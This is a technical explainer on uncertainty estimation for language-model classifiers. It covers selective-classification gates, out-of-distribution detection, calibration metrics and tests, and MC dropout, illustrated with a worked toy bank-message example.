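# Dropout sampling, ensembles and out-of-distribution detectors for uncertainty in language models

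## From a text to an embedding to a gated output

Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give each output of a machine learning model a number that indicates how far to trust it. Language models need it because they return an answer for any text. A classifier that sorts messages into two categories, for example, will also assign one of them to a recipe sent to it by mistake. The probability that the classifier assigns to its answer is a first guide, and researchers have proposed many others. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs the model repeatedly with parts of it switched off at random. A deep ensemble uses the disagreement among several trained models. A density score measures how sparse the training data are around a new text.

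Much of the practical interest is in the gate, a rule that releases an output if its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise withholds it or passes it to a person. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a user who asks whether Xanax, an addictive drug, would help with anxiety. The system answers yes regardless of how severe the anxiety is. With an uncertainty score, it might have passed the question to a professional instead. The general aim is to build systems that "know what they don't know", as Rudner and Toner (2024) put it in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*.

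AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, provides another reason to estimate uncertainty. In *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, Charlie Steiner (2023) considers a model that rates how good a situation is by human standards, and asks for the error bars on that rating. One use for them is to correct the optimizer's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated.

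Steiner tentatively ranked ensembles first, with the other methods close behind. The evidence was thin for anyone working with text, since it came from a benchmark of small photographs, language modelling with LSTMs (an older kind of network that processes a text one step at a time) and heart scans. Steiner therefore asked for benchmarks on a transformer language model, the architecture behind nearly all current systems, and later added a note that the review had neglected the whole field of uncertainty in learned representations, which includes density scores. At least one transformer test existed by then. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) compared plain probabilities, dropout and a trained error predictor on BERT, an early transformer.

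### The path of one text

Suppose a bank sorts incoming messages into complaints and everything else, and a customer writes, "You charged me twice for one transfer." The encoder splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and returns an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the text. In the base version of BERT, this vector has 768 entries. The head, often a single linear layer, then turns the embedding into one number per class, and the softmax function converts those numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one. In this example, "complaint" might get a probability of 0.88.

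Models for other tasks use the same two parts. In a reward model, which rates how good a response is, the head returns a single score. In a model that writes text, the head returns probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats for every token.

The uncertainty score that takes the least compute needs only this single pass. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave the name softmax response to the highest class probability, which neural network researchers had for years known informally as a measure of confidence. Subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score, which is 0.12 for the bank's message. This score is the baseline that any method using more compute has to improve on.

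Geifman and El-Yaniv write the gated system as a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g equals 1 when the confidence reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The pair returns f(x) if g(x) = 1 and "don't know" if g(x) = 0. Coverage is the share of inputs with g(x) = 1, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. They use labelled examples to choose the threshold for a target error rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their network misclassified about 6.5 percent of images. With the target set at 1 percent, the gated system classified 78.6 percent of the test images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong.

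That result comes with a guarantee that, with 99.9 percent confidence, the true error rate is below the computed bound. The proof assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. A bank can't be sure of this, because a customer can paste anything into a message box.

### Three inputs: familiar, ambiguous and unfamiliar

Real embeddings have too many dimensions to draw, so in this example the bank's encoder returns only two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Embeddings of complaints are centred at (1, 0) and those of other messages at (−1, 0). The two classes are equally common, and each spreads around its centre in a bell curve with standard deviation 1 along z₁ and 0.5 along z₂.

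Bayes' rule now fixes the log-odds of "complaint", meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other class:

log-odds = [(z₁ + 1)² − (z₁ − 1)²] / 2 = 2z₁

The second coordinate adds the same amount to both sides, so it cancels. If the head uses exactly this formula, it is perfectly calibrated on such data. For example, 88 percent of the messages it gives a probability of 0.88 are complaints.

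Three messages arrive. Message P is from the customer who was charged twice. Message Q reads "Well, that was quick", and its sender may be pleased or sarcastic. Message U is the soup recipe, which someone pasted into the wrong window.

| Input | Embedding | Kind of text | Probability of "complaint" | Softmax response as uncertainty (1 − highest probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | familiar | 0.881 | 0.119 |
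| Q | (0, 0) | familiar but ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| U | (1, 3) | unfamiliar | 0.881 | 0.119 |

U lies six standard deviations from either centre in the second direction. Only about two in a billion of the bank's ordinary messages would land that far out on either side. But the head uses only the first coordinate, which is the same for U and P, so both get 0.881. The baseline can detect that Q is ambiguous but not that U is unusual.

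The baseline works reasonably well on ordinary messages. Without a gate, the classifier errs on 15.9 percent of them. With a gate at a threshold of 0.2, the bank releases about 67 percent of them and the classifier errs on 6.8 percent of those. But the bank also releases the recipe. Better training of the head would not prevent this, because the head is already ideal for telling complaints from other messages, and that task does not depend on the second coordinate.

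### Two kinds of uncertainty

Q and U are uncertain for different reasons. The uncertainty at Q is aleatoric, which means that it comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and that more data of the same kind would not remove it. The training data are already about as dense around Q as around P, and another thousand labelled messages near Q would still split half and half. The uncertainty at U is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of training data and that more data would reduce it. There are no training data near U, and a few dozen labelled texts would do much to settle what belongs there. U is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that comes from a different source than the training data.

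A common measure of how undecided a prediction is, whatever the reason, is its entropy. For class probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes the maximum is 1 bit, which Q reaches. P and U both have 0.53 bits, so entropy is no improvement on softmax response for these inputs.

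In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) created essentially the same example with images. They trained a model on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, then showed it photographs of clothing. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. For the clothing, it could take any value, and the same picture could get a high entropy from one model and a low one from another trained on the same data. Ensembles exploit that variation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar confusion on a larger scale. They took photographs from a standard training set that show several objects, and so have several valid labels, and compared them with photographs from outside the set's classes. Scores based on the class probabilities ranked an outside photograph as more uncertain only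 about 60 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either depending on the model and the features it uses. For example, an encoder that also took in the customer's last five messages might give Q different embeddings for the sarcastic writer and the grateful one, which would remove the "irreducible" ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for familiar inputs. It measures how often each label would occur for texts like the input, and the bank's data contain no such frequencies for soup recipes.

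To separate the two kinds numerically takes more than one prediction for the same input. These may come from the members of an ensemble or from repeated passes with dropout. If M predictions p₁ to p_M (each now a full set of class probabilities) have the average p̄, their mutual information is

I = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

that is, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions. The usual reading takes H(p̄) as the total uncertainty, the average entropy as the aleatoric part and I as the epistemic part. The idea goes back at least to Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, who wanted to choose which examples to have labelled next. They looked for inputs on which the averaged prediction is undecided while each individual setting of the parameters is confident, so that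 the settings must disagree. Put another way, as in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the right parameters.

If both members of a two-member ensemble give "complaint" a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5, all the entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is 0, so the uncertainty is all ambiguity. If one member gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits. The mutual information is then 0.92 bits, which comes from the members' disagreement. Softmax response on the averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

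Mutual information understates how much the members differ when each one is hesitant, a known criticism that Gillis and Trappenberg report. For example, if two members give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they favour opposite classes, yet the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. The problem may be serious in practice. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues, in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty fell to near-random performance once the data contained a non-trivial amount of aleatoric uncertainty. This result is particularly relevant to text because ordinary language is full of ambiguity.

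### Is the input unfamiliar, or is the answer wrong?

A gate can work from either question, and researchers have mostly studied them separately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, describes OOD detection as identifying samples from a different distribution and misclassification detection as identifying wrong predictions on familiar data. The two look alike in code because both put a threshold on a score. But P and Q are equally familiar, and the answer is wrong 12 percent of the time for P and half the time for Q. U's embedding gives little information about whether its label is right. "Complaint" is the wrong label for a recipe, but a furious complaint in heavy dialect might have the same embedding, and then the label would be right.

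Li and colleagues emphasize this difference most. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has the features that tell cats from dogs. Their text experiment uses BART, a transformer trained here on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. With every probability-based score they used, more than 95 percent of inputs from a second dataset, SNLI, also passed, as did more than 92 percent from a third, QNLI. Random scores would pass 95 percent of inputs from any dataset, so the probability-based scores were almost useless for detecting unfamiliar text here.

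A count of missed OOD inputs treats misses on SNLI and QNLI alike, though they may do different amounts of harm. SNLI has the same three-way task as MNLI, applied to sentences from photo captions, so many of the answers released there may well be correct. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which MNLI's labels do not fit.

Li and colleagues extend their objection to epistemic uncertainty. With endless familiar data, a model's parameters settle and mutual information shrinks to zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. For example, any number of bank heads that had all learned 2z₁ exactly would agree about the recipe. This fits poorly with the definition in Mukhoti and colleagues, under which uncertainty at U stays high until something like U enters the training set. Mutual information measures uncertainty about parameters, so it tracks missing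 data only where training still allows parameter values that give different predictions. Models trained on a few thousand texts are far from the limit of endless data, so an ensemble may still disagree at U, but how much has to be measured experimentally.

A gate meant to reduce wrong answers blocks too much if it rejects everything unfamiliar, because models can get a fair share of unfamiliar questions right. Kamath and colleagues made this point about question answering in 2020. They trained BERT on one dataset, tested it on an even mix of that dataset and another, and required 80 percent accuracy among the questions it answered. With a threshold on the softmax probability, the model could answer only 48.2 percent of the questions, because the probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar half. They also trained a small classifier to predict the model's errors from its top probabilities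 and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The classifier's training examples included some from a third dataset, and it raised coverage to 56.1 percent. A perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones would have allowed 74.9 percent.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best gate for cases where both questions matter. It is a weighted sum of the chance that the answer is wrong and a likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability under the unfamiliar source divided by its probability under the familiar one. Q would score high on the first term and U, presumably, on the second. The ratio's numerator is difficult because nobody knows in advance where the unfamiliar texts will come from. Using a density score alone amounts to assuming that they are equally likely to land anywhere. Li and colleagues object that, in general, an input's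 probability under the familiar data gives no information about the ratio.

The two aims can also conflict. In the experiments of *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), which penalize both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers on familiar ones, better OOD detection often directly worsened the gate's performance. The relative performance of the methods changed with the share of unfamiliar inputs and the size of the penalties. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) still describes evaluation on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together as under-explored. A method's published OOD detection results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would decide which of the bank's answers to release.

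## How an uncertainty score is judged

An uncertainty score can be good in three ways, and papers often report only one. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. Discrimination is how well the score ranks bad cases above good ones. Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among those that a gate releases. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) sorts nine common measures into these three groups, and in its experiments the ranking of the methods changed with the measure.

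Two small models show how much these properties can differ. Each labels 100 of the bank's messages. The two-level model gives 60 labels a confidence of 0.9, and 51 of those are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 28 are correct. The constant model gives all 100 labels a confidence of 0.8, and 80 are correct.

### Calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by their confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

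ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. The number of bins is up to the researcher. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, use 10 equal-width bins, and Khallaf and Sharoff use 15.

The two-level model has an accuracy of 0.85 in its upper bin and 0.70 in its lower one, so

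ECE = 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.6| = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07

The model is overconfident when it reports 0.9 and underconfident when it reports 0.6. These errors nearly cancel in the overall averages (a mean confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.79), which is why expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy within each confidence bin.

The constant model has an ECE of 0, but it is useless for gating because any threshold releases either all of its labels or none. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) proves that a classifier is always calibrated if it groups the inputs in any way and reports, for each input, how often each class occurs in that input's group. Putting all inputs in one group gives a constant model, while giving each input its own group gives the best possible classifier, and both have an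 ECE of 0.

The Brier score mixes calibration with something closer to usefulness. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in the chosen label and y_i is 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise. (The original version sums over all classes.) The two-level model scores 0.166. Of this, 0.0055 is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the bins, and the other 0.1605 comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers within each bin. Suppose someone replaced all 100 of its confidences with 0.79, its overall accuracy. The Brier score would then be 0.1659, which is practically the same. The replacement removes the calibration error and also removes all the information about which labels are riskier, and in this case the two effects happen to balance. A Brier score on its own therefore doesn't tell a gate's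 owner which of these changes took place.

A model can also score well on measures that reward accuracy and calibration together, such as the Brier score and log-likelihood, and still be miscalibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits and followed it during training. The versions with the best log-likelihood quite consistently failed a calibration test.

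### Ranking bad cases above good ones

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. Ties count half:

AUROC = P(u_bad > u_good) + ½ P(u_bad = u_good)

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. The two-level model has 21 wrong labels, 12 of them at the lower confidence, and 79 correct labels, 51 at the higher confidence. Pairing each wrong label with each correct one gives 21 × 79 = 1,659 pairs. The wrong label has the higher uncertainty in 612 pairs, and the two are tied in 795. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (612 + 397.5) / 1,659 = 0.61. For the constant model, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

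AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The false-positive rate at 95 percent detection (FPR95) looks at one demanding threshold:

FPR95 = P(u_good ≥ t), where t is the highest threshold with P(u_bad ≥ t) ≥ 0.95

FPR95 is the share of good cases that the gate withholds when it is set to catch 95 percent of the bad ones. If the two-level model withholds all its labels at 0.6, it catches only 12 of its 21 errors. To catch 95 percent, it has to withhold every label, so its FPR95 is 100 percent, no better than the constant model's. Some papers swap the roles of good and bad, as Li and colleagues did when they fixed the share of familiar inputs that pass. Rates from the two versions are not comparable.

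The AUROC of an uncertainty score depends on what counts as a bad case, so it means little unless that is stated. For example, the uncertainty score could be the distance of the bank's second coordinate, z₂, from zero. The AUROC is close to 1 if the bad cases are texts like the soup recipe, which lies far out in this direction, but it is exactly 0.5 if they are wrong labels on ordinary messages, because z₂ has no connection with the label.

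Xiao and colleagues use the reversed pair proportion, a measure related to AUROC. It counts the pairs in which a correct prediction has lower confidence than a wrong one and divides by N², the number of ordered pairs. For the two-level model it is 9 × 28 / 10,000, or 0.025. The measure is sensitive to accuracy. If accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent and the quality of the ranking stays the same, it falls by 44 percent because there are fewer pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A low value may therefore come from an accurate classifier with a mediocre uncertainty score.

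### Errors among the released answers

The risk-coverage curve is the closest of these measures to what a gate does. For each k from 1 to N, release the k answers with the lowest uncertainty and record their error rate. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of those rates:

AURC = (1/N) Σ_k (errors among the k least uncertain answers) / k

If the bank releases only the labels that the two-level model scored at 0.9, coverage is 60 percent and the error rate falls from 21 to 15 percent. When ties are ordered randomly, the AURC is 0.164. A random ranking of the same labels would give 0.21, and a ranking that put every error last would give 0.025.

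| Measure | Better when | Two-level model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | lower | 0.07 | 0 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.166 | 0.160 |
| AUROC for wrong labels | higher | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| FPR95 for wrong labels | lower | 100% | 100% |
| AURC | lower | 0.164 | 0.200 |

The constant model does better on ECE and on the Brier score, where its one extra correct label helps, but worse on AUROC and AURC. So someone choosing a model for a gate based on calibration alone would pick the wrong one.

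AURC also has a weakness, because it falls whenever the classifier becomes more accurate. A constant model that was right 90 percent of the time would have an AURC of 0.10 and easily beat the two-level model, even though it gives every answer the same uncertainty score. Khallaf and Sharoff report a remedy that Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed in 2025, which rescales the area so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On this scale the two-level model gets 0.25 and any constant model gets 0. The rescaled number is better for comparing uncertainty scores. The raw area, or the error rate at the coverage the bank needs, is better for comparing whole systems, since a bank has no reason to ignore a gain in accuracy. The choice matters especially for ensembles, because averaging several models can change the answers as well as the uncertainty.

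### Turning a distance into a probability

The recipe lies six standard deviations from the nearest class centre. We can rank inputs by this distance, so we can evaluate it with AUROC and a risk-coverage curve. We cannot compute its ECE, because ECE compares predicted probabilities with accuracy, and a distance is not a probability.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates how researchers have evaluated several dozen uncertainty methods. It lists MC dropout under calibration, Mahalanobis-type distances under ranking, and deep ensembles under both. Published results therefore often lack a common metric for comparing MC dropout with these distances.

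One way to turn the score into a confidence is to rescale it to between 0 and 1 and subtract the result from 1. Khallaf and Sharoff do this whenever a measure requires confidence. This makes ECE computable, but the result is not a true probability. Suppose rescaling means dividing by the largest distance in the test set. If that distance is 3, a message at distance 1 gets a confidence of 0.67. If someone then adds the recipe, at distance 6, the same message gets 0.83. The ECE changes although the message and the model have not, so it reflects the rescaling at least as much as the distance.

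A better solution is a recalibration map, a function that converts a score into an estimated probability that the model's answer is correct. The map is fitted on labelled examples that the model was not trained on. Three types are in common use.

Temperature scaling applies to class probabilities. The head's raw outputs z_k, called logits, are divided by one number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

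T is usually chosen to maximize the likelihood of the labelled examples. Changing T doesn't change the predicted labels, as Xiao and colleagues note. If the bank's head had returned log-odds of 4 for message P instead of the correct 2, its confidence would have been 0.982, and T = 2 would lower it to 0.881. But P and the recipe have the same logits, so they get the same confidence at every temperature.

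Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to any real-valued score s:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·s)))

The numbers a and b come from the labelled examples. If the score is a distance, b should turn out negative, so that answers on more distant inputs get a lower probability. Isotonic regression assumes even less about the shape of the curve. It finds the best-fitting step function that never falls as confidence rises, or never rises as distance grows. For instance, if answers at confidence 0.7 were right 75 percent of the time and an equal number at 0.8 were right 71 percent of the time, isotonic regression would give both groups 0.73.

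These maps depend on the examples used to fit them. About one in a hundred of the bank's ordinary messages is more than 3 standard deviations from its own centre, and almost none is near 6. Platt scaling would still return a probability for the recipe by extending its curve into a region without data, and isotonic regression would repeat the value of its last step. The probability that the input is unfamiliar is a different quantity. To get it, the bank would need examples of unfamiliar texts and a guess at how often they arrive.

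Recalibrating a gate's scores with a strictly increasing map h can change the ECE but not the AUROC, FPR95 or AURC, because those three depend only on the order of the scores, and h(s_i) > h(s_j) exactly when s_i > s_j. In the two-level model, mapping 0.9 to 0.85 and 0.6 to 0.70 lowers the ECE on these 100 labels from 0.07 to 0, though it would probably not be exactly 0 on new labels. The AUROC stays at 0.61. Mapping both values to 0.79 also gives an ECE of 0, but it makes every pair a tie, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. Isotonic regression also creates ties where it merges groups, so it can change the AUROC a little.

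With two classes, temperature scaling keeps inputs in the same order of confidence. With three or more, it can change the order, because the scaled confidence depends on all the probabilities. For example, an input with probabilities 0.51, 0.489 and 0.001 starts with lower confidence than one with 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185. At T = 2, their highest probabilities become 0.49 and 0.48, so the first input now ranks higher.

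Apart from such cases, recalibrating a single score cannot improve a gate, because the gate still releases the same answers at 60 percent coverage. Recalibration does let the bank read the threshold as a probability of error, which makes the threshold easier to choose, and it puts different scores on the same scale so the bank can combine them.

### Why the binned estimate is biased

ECE is measured on a limited sample, so even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy will differ from its stated confidence by chance. The formula takes the absolute value of each difference, so positive and negative differences can't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model had given the same 100 confidences as the two-level model, its measured ECE would have averaged 0.043, more than half of the 0.07 observed.

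The source of the bias is easier to see with squared gaps. Let r_i = y_i − c_i be the residual of prediction i. The squared gap in a bin is

(Σ_i r_i)² / n_b² = [Σ_i r_i² + Σ_{i≠j} r_i r_j] / n_b²

For a calibrated model, the products of different residuals average to zero. At a confidence of 0.9, for example, two answers are both right 81 percent of the time, and the product is 0.01. Exactly one is right 18 percent of the time, and the product is −0.09. Both are wrong 1 percent of the time, and the product is 0.81, so the weighted average is 0. But the squares r_i² are never negative, so they raise the estimate. For the two-level model, the squared gap averages 0.0055 over the two bins with the squares and 0.0020 without them.

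In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate the size of this effect for a calibrated two-class model whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K equal bins and n predictions, the squared estimate averages about K/(6n) when its true value is zero. With 15 bins and 1,000 predictions, this is 0.0025, or a typical gap of 5 percentage points. The effect is smaller when most predictions are near 0 or 1, as they often are for fine-tuned classifiers. Even so, a difference of one or two percentage points in ECE on a small test set means little without a measure of the noise.

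Using fewer bins reduces this noise but introduces the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Suppose that half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92 percent of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78 percent of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the estimated error, though confidence is off by 10 points for every answer in it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with fixed bins and ever more data, the estimate converges to a value at or below the true error. They also ran simulations on the same pair of bell curves as the bank's first coordinate. The estimates were almost always too high for calibrated models. For an uncalibrated model they could be too high or too low, and more data per bin made underestimates more likely.

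No cleverer choice of bins removes the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, for any estimator of the squared error and any sample size, some distribution of the data makes the estimator wrong on average by a fixed amount. The trouble comes from models whose error swings rapidly between positive and negative as confidence changes, so that no finite sample reveals the pattern. Their own proposal, rankECE, avoids bins. Sort the predictions by confidence, multiply each residual by the next one, and average:

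rankECE = (1/n) Σ_i r_(i) r_(i+1)

Neighbours in this list have nearly the same confidence, so they share nearly the same calibration gap, and the expected product is roughly the gap squared. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n provided the gap does not vary too much.

They tested rankECE on four sentiment classifiers of the BERT family, with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. It was substantially closer to the reference value than the binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers and unreliably for the other two, and a user could not have known in advance which two would work well. The reference value was also an estimate, computed from 50,000 reviews using a binned formula with a bias correction, so this comparison is less conclusive than the paper's simulations, where the true value is known.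 The method handles two classes, or a right-or-wrong outcome, which is enough for a gate.

### Testing whether a model is calibrated

A statistical test checks whether the measured calibration error could be due to chance, not how large it is. The null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated. The p-value is the probability that a perfectly calibrated model would give a test statistic at least as large as the observed one, and the test rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 0.05. A constant model that always predicts the average accuracy satisfies the null hypothesis, so passing such a test is not evidence that a score can rank answers.

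Consistency resampling can use almost any calibration statistic, but it is usually used with the binned ECE. The version by Vaicenavicius and colleagues first draws a new set of predictions, with replacement, from the model's own. It then draws a random label for each prediction, using the predicted probabilities as if they were true, and computes the ECE of this artificial dataset. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial ECEs at least as large as the real one. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a simpler variant that keeps the predictions and redraws only the labels. In its toy example, an ECE of 0.179, averaged over the classes, has a p-value of about 0.016, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the model is calibrated.

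The two-level model requires no simulation because the probabilities can be calculated exactly. With the confidences held fixed, a calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.07 or more in 17 percent of samples, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. The much older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes as a chi-squared comparison of expected and observed counts, gives nearly the same result, with a p-value of 0.19.

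Passing the test does not show that the two-level model is calibrated. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, each of its two gaps would be about four standard deviations, and the test would easily reject calibration. The test also misses errors that cancel within a bin, because they do not affect the binned ECE.

A test can also wrongly reject a calibrated model. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, simulated 10,000 datasets from a perfectly calibrated model, each with 250 predictions over 10 classes. Consistency resampling with the standard ECE rejected calibration more often than the chosen significance level allows, and the p-values became less reliable with more classes. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes another problem for models that predict a number, as reward models do. Resampling from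 the full predicted distribution assumes that the whole distribution is right, so the test may reject a model whose predicted averages are perfectly calibrated.

Widmann and colleagues propose a kernel test instead. Its null hypothesis is strong calibration, meaning that among all inputs with the same full set of class probabilities, the classes occur with exactly those frequencies. The statistic is the squared kernel calibration error, an average over pairs of inputs:

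SKCE = average over i < j of (e_i − g_i)ᵀ k(g_i, g_j) (e_j − g_j)

Here g_i is the vector of predicted probabilities, e_i has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and k is a weight that is large when the two predictions are similar. In the experiments, k falls exponentially with the distance between g_i and g_j. As with rankECE, the products average to zero for a calibrated model, and the test uses no bins. The p-value comes from the statistic's large-sample distribution, which can be approximated by resampling. In the same simulations, this test had an error rate close to the chosen one and detected the two uncalibrated models well. A more cautious version, with bounds that hold for any distribution, detected little.

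The kernel test can miss an error because the sample is too small or because the weight k is too broad or too narrow. Widmann and colleagues left the effect of the choice of k to future work. The test can also reject because of errors that don't matter to a gate, such as wrong probabilities for the third and fourth most likely classes. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) extends the method to any model that returns a probability distribution and offers versions of the statistic that take less compute.

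*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses bins again but removes the bias. The null hypothesis is again perfect calibration, and the alternative is an error that varies smoothly with the prediction and is above some size. The statistic is the binned squared error without the r_i² terms, which for the two-level model is the 0.0020 from above. The right number of bins depends on how quickly the error varies, so the adaptive version tries 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a stricter threshold for each, and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds the threshold for any number of bins.

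Their results show that the raw ECE is a poor guide. They applied the test to three versions of one image classifier, MobileNet-v2, each recalibrated differently, using 8,000 images. The version with an ECE of 1.76 percent passed and the one with 1.69 percent failed. Lee and colleagues themselves point to a wider gap for another network, where a version with 1.84 percent passed and one with 1.57 percent failed, but the failing version had only a few distinct confidence values and went through a different test.

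There is a proven limit on how small an error any test can detect. For K classes and n examples, the limit shrinks like n^(−2s/(4s+K−1)), where s describes the smoothness of the error. With s = 1, detecting an error half as large takes almost six times as many examples for two classes and about ninety times as many for ten. If the error is continuous but there is no limit on how fast it varies, no test can reliably detect it at any sample size.

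A classifier can pass T-Cal and still have calibration errors that are too small or vary too quickly for the test to detect. Lee and colleagues say that a pass is only an absence of significant evidence of miscalibration, but that one may use the classifier as if it were calibrated until such evidence appears. For a gate, this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since the easiest way to pass is to test on very few examples. Under Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, a small sample instead raises the certified error rate, so the gate has to release fewer answers to meet its target.

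## Dropout sampling

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. During training, it sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, using a new random pattern of zeros, or mask, for every example. Most software divides the surviving values by 1 − p to keep each unit's average value the same. After training, developers normally switch dropout off, and the model gives one fixed answer for each input.

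Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves dropout on at inference, so the same text gets a slightly different answer on every pass. The variation among these answers serves as the uncertainty score. A model that already has dropout layers needs no new training for this.

### From one text to many predictions

A BERT classifier has dropout inside every encoder layer and once more between the embedding and the head, usually at a rate of 0.1. The user chooses which of these dropout layers stay active during sampling. If all of them do, each sample requires a full pass through the model. If only the last one does, the encoder runs once and only the head is repeated, which takes very little compute.

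The model then makes T passes with fresh masks. Each pass t gives class probabilities p⁽ᵗ⁾, and their average is p̄. Three scores are common. One is mutual information, with the T passes as its predictions. The other two are

sampled maximum probability = 1 − max_k p̄_k

probability variance = (1/K) Σ_k (1/T) Σ_t (p_k⁽ᵗ⁾ − p̄_k)²

Sampled maximum probability is the softmax response of the averaged prediction, so it includes ambiguity. Variance, like mutual information, measures only how much the passes differ. Mutual information is often called BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", because Houlsby and colleagues used it for active learning.

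*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) shows that mutual information, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), is roughly half the sum, over all classes, of each class's variance divided by its average probability. The division matters for rare classes. A class with an average probability of 0.01 can have a variance of at most 0.0099, however much the passes disagree about it, so a gate based on plain variance will tend to overlook it.

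They tested this on photographs of the retina, using a Bayesian network that samples its weights differently from dropout. They counted a miss when the gate released a severe case with a harmless label, and measured the area under the curve of misses against coverage, where lower is better. The area was 0.650 for the summed variance of the severe classes, 0.436 for mutual information, and 0.285 for their own score, which uses the divided variance of the severe classes. With MC dropout, their score rose to 0.419, hardly better than mutual information at 0.425. A score that works well with one sampling method may therefore need retesting with another.

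### The bank's three messages

In the bank example, the head computes the log-odds of "complaint" as 2z₁. Suppose dropout acts only on the embedding, at a rate of 0.5, and doubles the coordinates it keeps. The log-odds are then 4z₁ when the mask keeps z₁ and 0 otherwise. For P, half the passes give a probability of 0.982 and the other half give 0.5. The average is 0.741, with an entropy of 0.825 bits. The single passes have an average entropy of 0.565 bits, so the mutual information is 0.26 bits, or 0.18 nats.

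| Input | Single-pass probabilities | Sampled maximum probability | Probability variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (familiar) | 0.982 or 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.26 bits |
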